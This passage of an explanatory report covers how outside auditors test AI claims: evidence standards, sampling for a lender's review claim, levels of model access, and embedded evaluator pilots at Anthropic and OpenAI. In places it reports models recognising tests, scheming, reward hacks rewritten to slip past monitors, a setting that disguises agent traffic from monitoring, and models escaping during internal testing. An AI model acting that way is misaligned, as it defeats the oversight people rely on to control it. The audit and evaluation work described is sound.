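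| Pre-release evaluation | A model's behaviour in tests | The evaluator's tests, sometimes the developer's thresholds | Before release, often a few weeks | "We found no evidence that…" | That the ability is absent, or that the released version is the same |
| AAL-1 audit | One system and related decisions | The company's claims and relevant standards | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems found | That the company concealed nothing |
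| AAL-2 audit | One or more systems and wider company practices | The company's claims and relevant standards | Months | The claims and practices sampled hold up | That there are no hidden systems or fraud |

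## What evidence and methods does an auditor need beyond the summary?

The lender's third-quarter report has a new line on credit scoring: "A person reviews every refusal." The regional bank that may rent the model likes this because a human reviewer could catch some of the model's mistakes, and it asks an outside auditor for an opinion on the claim. The auditor can't base that opinion on the report alone, because the report doesn't define "review" and the claim came from the head of personal lending, who runs the reviews.

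### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

The IAASB's standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, covers audits of financial statements, but most of it applies to AI audits too. It requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, as any assurance engagement does, and it divides the quality of evidence into relevance and reliability. Under the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), auditors need more evidence when an error is more likely and less when the evidence is better. Adding more poor evidence may not help. If twenty managers all heard about the reviews from the head of personal lending, interviewing them adds little to interviewing him.

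The relevance of audit evidence depends partly on where the auditor starts. She could pick 50 entries from the list of completed reviews and trace each one to a refused application. That would show whether the recorded reviews took place, but it couldn't reveal refusals that nobody reviewed, because they aren't on the list. To find those, she has to start from the refused applications and look for a review of each one.

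IAASA gives some rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from an independent outside source is usually better than evidence from inside the company. What the auditor sees for herself is better than what she hears about, documents are better than spoken answers, and originals are better than copies. Internal records are more reliable when the company controls who can create and change them.

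A manager's account ranks low as evidence because he chooses what to mention, may misremember it, and may benefit from a good result. The scoring system's log entry for 14 August ranks higher because the system recorded it before anyone knew an auditor would ask about it. But if the lender copies the log into a spreadsheet and emails it to the auditor, someone may have dropped rows, so she should extract the data herself or watch someone do it.

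These rules have exceptions. If the software fills in "reviewed: yes" by default, the original log is no more reliable than the manager's word. Outside data can also change while the company holds it. *AS 1105*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for audits of listed companies, requires an auditor who gets outside data through the company to learn how the company received and processed it. She must also test whether the company altered the data, or test the controls that protect it. These requirements apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The same checks would suit the credit bureau files that feed the lender's scoring model.

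ISA 500 is under revision. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed a new definition of audit evidence for "today's digital environment", with comments due by 15 December. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The IAASB chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so auditors of AI will have to work out the details themselves.

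### Ways of getting evidence

The simplest method is inquiry, or asking people. The auditor might ask the chatbot's engineers how they decide that an answer is wrong, then ask customer-service staff the same question. If the two groups disagree, the reported error rate depends on which group counted the errors. A frank answer can reveal a problem in minutes. But under ISA 500, inquiry alone ordinarily isn't enough to conclude that a control works or that a claim is free of serious error.

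Inspection means examining records. To find out who approved version 7 of the scoring model in April, the auditor reads the approval ticket and its editing history. The ticket is weak evidence if anyone could have changed it months later.

An auditor can also observe people at work. She might spend an afternoon with the staff who check flagged chatbot conversations and see whether they read the whole exchange. She learns only how they worked that afternoon, and people may work more carefully with an auditor in the room. Comparing their speed that day with the logs from an ordinary day can help her detect this.

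Recalculation checks arithmetic. The lender reported a gap of 0.9 points between predicted and actual default rates, so the auditor recalculates both rates from the underlying loans. This would catch a faulty spreadsheet formula, but not loans missing from the spreadsheet.

In re-performance, the auditor carries out the lender's procedure herself. For example, she runs the fair-lending test on version 7 and compares her result with the one on file. For audits of the largest online platforms, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) calls for tests when algorithms are audited. Its examples include independently reproducing a company's accuracy figures and testing in a simulated environment.

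She can also compare results with expected patterns, a method accountants call analytical procedures. Suppose the fraud tool usually blocks about 400 payments a week but blocks 150 in a week with normal traffic. Fraudsters may have attempted less fraud that week, or the supplier may have changed the model. She can't tell which from the drop alone, but she knows which week to investigate. She could then write to the supplier directly, so that the reply doesn't pass through the lender. This method is called external confirmation.

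### The records to request

For an AI system, the auditor's request would include at least the following records.

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether the tests covered the model customers got, with the same cut-off score, instructions and filters |
| Data lineage (where data came from and what people did to it) | Whether test cases were also in the training data, and who removed which rows |
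| Raw test outputs, including failed and abandoned runs | Whether the reported score is typical or the best of several |
| Production logs | What the system did with real customers |
| Change history | Which test results are out of date |
| Incident tickets | When staff first knew about a problem, and whether the report left any out |
| Risk acceptances | Who allowed an exception, until when, and on what information |
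| Minutes of release decisions | Whether the people who approved a release had seen the bad results |
| Supplier contracts | Whether the lender may test the product, see its logs and learn of changes |

Companies are probably most tempted to leave out failed runs. If a bad model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, a team that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), which it could report without falsifying any output.

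The auditor should send her list early, because some records are deleted quickly. The lender, for example, used to delete chatbot conversations after 30 days. IAASA notes that an auditor may have to ask a company to keep data longer or run her tests while the data still exist.

She also needs a right to the records. Under the EU's rules, a large platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls and all present and past measurements before the work starts. It must then give her access to the necessary data, staff, premises and test environments, including those of subcontractors. The lender isn't a large platform, so its auditor would need similar terms in her contract.

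An auditor of a frontier developer could also need training records. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for deception, argues that tests of the finished model won't be enough to assess the risk of "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims. It wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, the training data, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to offer such assessments, so it has an interest in the demand for them.

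### Tracing "a person reviews every refusal"

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through a similar claim about an AI agent at an imaginary firm, that "a person approves every external email". Before anyone reads the records, the claim needs a stated policy and version, a defined set of actions and period, a list of the records and who writes each, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise the firm could look at the results first and then choose a definition that fits them.

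The auditor and the lender therefore define "reviews". Under the lender's policy, a trained underwriter must open the applicant's file before the refusal goes out, have the authority to reverse it, and write down a reason that fits the case. The period is July to September. Because the claim covers every refusal, one proven exception makes it false.

Next, she compares the lending team's list of reviewed refusals, which has 6,010 entries, with the scoring system's production log, which shows 6,250 applications that version 7 marked for refusal. She checks each record against the other and finds 6,000 matches. The ten unmatched entries on the list are tests of the review software. The other 250 refusals in the log have no review.

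The log belongs to the lender too, so it could also have gaps. An outside firm posts the refusal letters, and its records show that it sent 6,238. Reviewers reversed 12 of the 6,250 refusals, which leaves 6,238, so the numbers agree. The auditor also matches the names, because a missing refusal and a duplicate letter could cancel out.

Zhao considers this second, independently written record essential, even where a company's logs have digital signatures. A signature can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that the log is complete. In the imaginary firm, the agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A check that links each entry to the previous one detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software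 revealed all 28.

Of the 250 refusals without a review, 230 came through the lender's mobile app. The app refuses low-scoring applicants immediately, without sending their applications to the reviewers. The head of personal lending had thought of these applicants as "ineligible" rather than refused. The app's settings and the complete review records for those days confirm that nobody looked at their files, so the claim is false.

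The other 20 date from a day in August whose review records the lender lost while moving to new storage. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who can't test an item in any suitable way should ordinarily count it as a failure of the control. Zhao would leave the 20 undecided and report the lost records as a separate fault, because a missing record doesn't prove that no review took place. The PCAOB's approach makes sense for deciding how far to rely on the reviews, since otherwise a company could improve its score by losing files. Zhao's is fairer for judging whether a particular underwriter broke the rules.

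The auditor still doesn't know whether the 6,000 recorded reviews were real. She has review times for all of them, so she doesn't need to take a sample. In 1,200 cases (20%), the reviewer opened and closed the file in less than ten seconds. Reviewers reversed only 12 refusals, or 0.2%. That rate could mean that the model is very good or that the reviewers agree with whatever it recommends.

To find out which, the auditor has to read the files. She draws 59 of the 5,988 confirmed refusals at random, without letting the lending team choose or see them beforehand. In 11 of the 59, the written reason doesn't fit the file. For instance, one high-income applicant's file has the note "insufficient income", which the reviewer had pasted into dozens of other files.

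The auditor interviews the reviewers separately, without their manager. Several mention a target of 50 cases an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each. One explains that reversing a refusal requires a form and a call to a supervisor, while confirming it takes one click. Neither fact was in the records she had requested.

Finally, she has two experienced underwriters from outside the lender decide all 59 cases again without seeing the model's score or the first reviewer's decision. Both would have approved 6 of them (10%). The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 4% to 21%, and underwriters who won't lose money on a bad loan may be more generous. But even 4% is twenty times the reviewers' reversal rate.

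She can now offer the lender a version of the line that the evidence supports:

> From July to September, underwriters recorded reviews for 6,000 of 6,250 refusals (96%). Refusals through the mobile app get no review. In a sample of 59 reviews, 11 gave a reason that did not fit the applicant's file.

Even a thorough audit can't verify all of the original claim. As Zhao points out about approvals, a record doesn't show what the person understood. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a file may have been thinking about something else.

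### How many cases are enough?

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a share p of all reviews are faulty. A review drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n reviews are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the fault rate were p, she would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no faults. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

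n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5%, this is 58.4, so she needs 59 cases. If all 59 are sound, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of reviews are faulty. To say that fewer than 1% are faulty, she needs 299 sound cases. The PCAOB gives a similar example, in which 60 items without a deviation support a tolerable rate of 5%.

To support "fewer than 5%" with one faulty case in the sample, the auditor needs 93 cases instead of 59. She also has to set the sample size in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad controls.

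The number of refusals hardly affects the sample size needed, unless there are very few of them. A sample of 59 would be enough for 6,000 refusals or 600,000. But the sample has to be random and come from a complete list. If she picks the cases that look suspicious, she may well find more faults, but she can't generalize the result to the other refusals. And if she had sampled the lending team's list without reconciling it first, even a very large sample would have missed the 230 app refusals.

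Even a perfect sample couldn't have justified the word "every". If all 59 sampled reviews had been sound, up to about 300 of the 5,988 confirmed refusals could still have had a faulty review. That may be tolerable when each mistake affects one loan and the applicant can appeal.

An upper limit of 1% isn't tolerable for a failure that could do enormous harm. Suppose the lender's chatbot has access to customer records and handles a million conversations a year. After 299 flawless tests, the auditor could conclude only that it would leak the whole customer database in fewer than 1% of conversations, which still allows almost 10,000 leaks a year. To support a claim of fewer than one leak in a million conversations, she would need about three million flawless tests.

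Three million tests wouldn't be enough either, because the formula assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a thief will try hundreds of unusual phrasings until one works. An update to the model could also make the results obsolete. For harms like this, the auditor is better off looking for a barrier that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. She could check that the chatbot's account can open only the current customer's record, then pay skilled attackers to try to get around that limit.

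### What AI adds to the tests

The auditor should use some tests that the developer has never seen. If the chatbot's developer knows the 200 questions in the usual test, it can train the model on them, perhaps by accident, and raise the score without making the chatbot better at anything else. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of just validating the company's choices, and they want protection against gaming.

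She also has to run each test several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot gives wrong advice on missed payments one time in ten, she has a 10% chance of seeing the mistake in one try and about a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). She still needs a variety of questions, because asking one question 59 times only supports a claim about that question. The sampling formula requires 59 separate cases drawn from those the claim covers.

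Auditors need to run new tests when a system is updated. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists changes that can matter after a model's release, such as training for a specialised field, a connection to web search, or the ability to read longer documents. The list also includes developments outside the company, such as a newly discovered way around the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. For the lender, the auditor could write that her conclusion covers version 7 with its current cut-off score and expires if either changes.

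A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The scoring model can't do this in any meaningful sense, but the language model behind the chatbot might. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of both tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers in the study did better than that developer's older models, so the problem may well have grown since.

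These results measure whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they introduced reasoning about being tested. The paper treats this as direct evidence that such awareness affects safety results. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models stated that they were being tested.

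According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. The refusal was useful, like an accountant's disclaimer, because a clean result would have misled readers.

An auditor can reduce the problem in a few ways. She can build tests from real conversations, with names removed, so they look less artificial. She can compare the model's answers in tests with its answers to similar requests in the production logs, where a large difference would be a warning sign. She can also count how often the model mentions a test, though it may recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers with access to the model's internals can go further. Hua and colleagues, whose work *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes, trained a model to behave differently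 in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. However, they already knew what they had trained the model to do, which an auditor usually wouldn't know.

### Audit risk, and what a good report saves

The sample of 59 assumed that the auditor would accept only a 5% chance of missing a serious fault rate. She can sometimes accept more, because a wrong opinion requires several things to go wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* distinguishes three risks. Inherent risk (IR) is how prone a claim is to serious error before any controls. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's controls won't prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it. The usual formula, as in *Materiality and Audit Risk*, multiplies them to get audit risk (AR), the risk that she signs a wrong opinion:

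AR = IR × CR × DR

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 0.8, because hurried reviewers can easily agree with a machine. The lender's internal auditors check the reviews every month. After testing their checks, she estimates that they would miss a serious problem half the time, so she sets control risk at 0.5. She can then accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%.

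If she can't rely on the internal checks at all, control risk is 1 and the acceptable detection risk falls to 0.05 / 0.8 = 6.25%, so she has to test more cases herself. Suppose the highest fault rate she can tolerate is 5%. Using the acceptable detection risk in the sampling formula in place of 0.05, she needs 41 flawless cases with reliable controls and 55 without them.

Other tests can reduce the sample further. The PCAOB splits detection risk into the chance that comparisons with expected patterns miss the error and the chance that detailed tests miss it. If a check of review times and reversals would miss a serious problem half the time, the auditor could accept a 25% chance that the detailed test misses it too, and read 28 files instead of 41.

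The formula is less precise than it looks. Its inputs are judgements, and the PCAOB warns that its version isn't meant to include every factor. Multiplying the risks also assumes they are unrelated, which would be wrong if the internal auditors and the outside auditor both relied on the lending team's list of 6,010 reviews.

The EU's rules for platforms use the same three risks but don't require auditors to multiply them. The European Commission expects auditors to examine a company's internal controls first and choose their tests based on what they find. Where the controls are weak, it expects them to combine several methods, such as studying logs and testing the system in a simulated environment.

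A good internal report can therefore save the lender money, but the auditor can't lower her assessment of control risk just because the report is well written. She has to test the controls behind it. The saving comes partly from those controls and partly from not having to reconstruct what happened. If each status includes a version, a date and a tester, she can go straight to the test record. If the report states that the search for AI systems left out the car-finance subsidiary, she knows where to start. If it had given separate counts of refusals and reviews, the 250 missing reviews would have been visible before she arrived.

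The auditor still has to check the report's figures. The PCAOB requires auditors to test whether information from the company is accurate and complete, or to test the controls that keep it so, and to judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. For example, an average review time of 70 seconds could be accurate but not detailed enough to show that 1,200 reviews took less than ten seconds.

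## How much access does an auditor need?

The lender's auditor compared the production log with the review records and learned that the mobile app had refused 230 people without a review. If the lender had only let her send invented applications to version 7 and read its decisions, she could have tested the model for months without learning this, because the code that skipped the reviewers isn't part of the model.

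### From queries to records

Black-box access, the lowest level, lets an auditor send inputs to a system and see the outputs. To test version 7, she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in how long the applicant has held accounts in the country, and see that the score falls as the history gets shorter. But she would think to test that field only if she already suspected it.

At the next level, the auditor also sees some of what comes before the output. For a language model, this can be the probability of each possible next word, or the "chain of thought", the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot whether she can skip a payment, and 1% of the time its answer begins with "Yes". An auditor who can only query the chatbot needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a "Yes", but one who can read the probabilities sees the 1% on the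 first try.

METR (2026) had a version of this access in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could query the finished model and a "railfree" variant, and read the raw chain of thought. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR similar access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

White-box access covers the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input. With version 7's weights, the auditor could see that account history has a large effect on the score even if she had never thought to test it. A language model's weights are much harder to interpret, but she could still experiment with them, for example by retraining a copy slightly to see whether an ability that safety training had suppressed comes back. Grey-box access means partial access to a model's internals.

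The last level covers the organisation's documents, staff, decisions and working systems. An auditor would need this level of access to learn who approved the new data source in April. She can have it without seeing the model's weights, which would not help her check the claim that "a person reviews every refusal".

### Is querying enough?

Much of the current debate goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that a model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds no problems may only have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to break the safeguards instead of guessing. She can also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden behaviour, or look for the internal causes of an answer.

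*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system gives concrete evidence about it, works on any kind of model, is easy to repeat and carries less risk than stronger access. This is compatible with Casper's position, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

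It also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which has become harder to defend. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Apollo Research (2026) says evaluators should have white-box access.

There is some direct evidence that deeper access helps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study of automated monitors, which watch AI agents for harmful behaviour. On average, the monitors caught 52% of this behaviour when they could not see the agent's reasoning and 80% when they could. Seeing the reasoning might help a human auditor more or less than it helped the monitors.

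The reasoning also has to reflect what the model is doing. Because of a technical error, Anthropic based rewards partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of the episodes in one stage of training. Such rewards put pressure on a model to write reasoning that earns them, whether or not it is accurate. An auditor who could read the reasoning but not the training records wouldn't know to trust the reasoning less.

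Researchers can also measure the value of access by planting a flaw and seeing which auditors find it. The lender could make a copy of version 7 that secretly deducts points for one postcode, then let one auditor query the copy and give another its weights. If only the second auditor finds the rule, the lender has some evidence that access to weights helps auditors find this type of flaw.

Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic did something similar with the monitors it uses during training. Anthropic tested them on known "reward hacks", in which a model earns its reward without properly doing the task, and the monitors reliably caught about 90%. It then had a model repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, but the results still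 depended heavily on how well the planted flaw was hidden.

Auditors learn more from missing a planted flaw than from finding one. A miss shows that their methods can fail, but they may find a flaw partly because they knew there was something to find, or because a deliberate flaw is neater than one that emerges over months of training. The number of planted flaws they find also gives only a rough idea of how many natural ones remain.

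### Testing the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is too limited and comes too late.

First, developers use new models internally, often long before release. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Second, the danger depends on the controls around a model as well as on the model itself. A test of the finished product can't show whether the company's monitors cover all its internal agents, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Third, models may recognise when they are being tested.

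The break-in at Hugging Face fits the first two reasons. OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing, so an evaluator who received the final version would have started work after the damage was done.

Apollo wants embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. METR carried out the first pilot in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found, among other things, that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's traffic and make monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and querying Claude would not have revealed it.

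Working on site doesn't guarantee access, however. In July and August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too many records to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

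### Seven things to agree in advance

Charnock and colleagues, including Stephen Casper, focus on the risks from AI that developers use internally. They set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before an embedded assessment begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; model alignment | At least these three |
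| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
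| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of a review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government as a last resort |

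A developer can give a reassuring figure for one part of its system while the problem lies in another. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators who could check only the monitors' accuracy would have missed this gap, so they also need to examine which activity the monitors cover. They should also check whether anyone reads the alarms in time to act on them.

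Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to get whatever information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's members instead default to sharing the minimum information necessary. The difference is largest when the evaluator doesn't yet know what is wrong, because she can't easily show that she needs a record if she has no idea what is in it.

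Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because a three-week review soon goes out of date, and because evaluators who stay can test whether a fix worked. Where this isn't feasible yet, they would accept periodic visits of flexible length, with follow-ups after incidents, as a temporary measure.

The developer should be able to redact sensitive information before publication, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator should keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. The developer should then publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that an evaluation may achieve little if its findings don't influence the developer's decisions.

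### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

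A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Two have published their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
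|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Systems and records | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's risk team | Selected models, including versions from partway through training; training data; monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; past transcripts |
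| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results for internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove trade secrets and other non-public information |

All three can tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

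The other two agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Accountants would probably class it as consulting rather than assurance.

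Anthropic's terms look more generous, but the right to redact can still keep a lot of evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

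An earlier METR review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Evaluators who see more secrets will have more that they can't publish, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is.

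### Does OpenAI's programme meet its pledge?

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It describes the pilot as a first step, with a broader assessment planned for early 2027.

Critics outside the programme object mostly to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined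 to confirm something.

The lender's auditor learned about the target of 50 cases an hour only from the reviewers. She might never have heard about it if the head of personal lending had chosen whom she could interview.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a pilot, and the new agreements give assessors much more access than METR had in June, when it could query GPT-5.6 Sol but needed OpenAI's approval for the text it published. The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge.

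The dispute is now about how much of OpenAI's work Apollo can examine. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). One of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert human control while OpenAI was using them internally. The six people studying the records can't answer that if the records cover only one part of one model's training.

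### Leaks, lawsuits and cost

Embedded evaluators add to the Frontier Model Forum's worry about leaks, because they see more secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident.

The usual ways to protect confidential information during an audit are to vet the evaluators, give them company laptops, log what they open and check what they take away. Their contracts can also bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Other fields have long used similar controls. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank has to provide a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In some US patent cases, the other side's experts must read source code on a secured computer and take no copies.

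On-site evaluation may be safer than remote evaluation. Remote evaluators often need login credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to steal the model's weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluation, but Charnock and colleagues expect physical controls to be stronger for the most sensitive systems. They add that, under strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

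Some of these remedies create problems for the evaluator. If she runs her tests on the developer's hardware, the developer may be able to see the questions and train its next model on them. In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue that both sides need privacy. The evaluator could write new questions for each visit and assume that the developer has seen the old ones, but this is expensive. A company that keeps evaluators away from unrelated work reduces leaks, but it also makes them less likely to notice a problem nobody asked them to look for.

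Developers may also fear what the evaluators will find. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, and a court could demand an embedded evaluator's notes in the same way. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that can't uncover anything embarrassing gives little assurance. They suggest confidentiality agreements and a right for the developer to correct errors and publish a response.

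They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published. This seems a bad idea, since readers would mostly see the assessments that went well. New York employers already have much the same freedom with their bias audits.

The last objection is cost. METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of computing, as well as people's time. The few organisations that can do this work may have to take people off other research. A standard contract and a single contact person at the developer would save some effort, and much of the set-up is like onboarding a new employee. OpenAI has said that the incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented even one such incident could easily save more than it cost.

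### What can a customer demand?

The lender's chatbot runs on a language model from an outside supplier. The lender is too small to send six people to the supplier's offices, and it wouldn't know how to use the model's weights. But it can query the model, knows its own customers, and can negotiate a contract.

The lender should begin by testing the chatbot on its own cases, including the Polish ones. Suppose the chatbot normally gets 2% of questions wrong. Each week, the lender draws 100 new questions from real conversations and investigates whenever the chatbot gets six or more wrong. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than once a year. If the supplier changes the model without saying so and the error rate rises to 10%, the lender has about a 94% chance of noticing in the first week.

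The contract can then cover what queries can't show. The lender could ask for:

- notice before the supplier changes the model, and the option to stay on the old version until the lender has tested the new one;
- logs of its own customers' conversations, kept for at least 90 days;
- prompt notice of incidents and newly discovered weaknesses that affect the version it uses;
- the full text of any outside assessment that the supplier cites in its marketing, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

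A lender reading such an assessment should check the version, what access the evaluators had, who chose the scope, and what the supplier refused or redacted. Transluce's report on OpenAI, for example, should cover most of these points.

A large supplier may refuse a small lender some of these terms. Several lenders could ask together, or share the cost of one auditor who examines the supplier and reports to all of them. If that fails too, the lender can still limit the damage from a bad answer. It could let the chatbot explain a customer's payment schedule but have staff handle any request to change it, and it could keep a way to switch the chatbot off without closing customer service.

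## What did outsiders find when they checked AI developers' own risk reports?

The fullest public record of outsiders checking an AI developer's self-assessment concerns Anthropic's risk reports. METR, an evaluator that now has a team inside Anthropic, has published five reviews of these reports since October 2025. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all five but accepted the argument behind the rating much less often.

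### The August 2026 report

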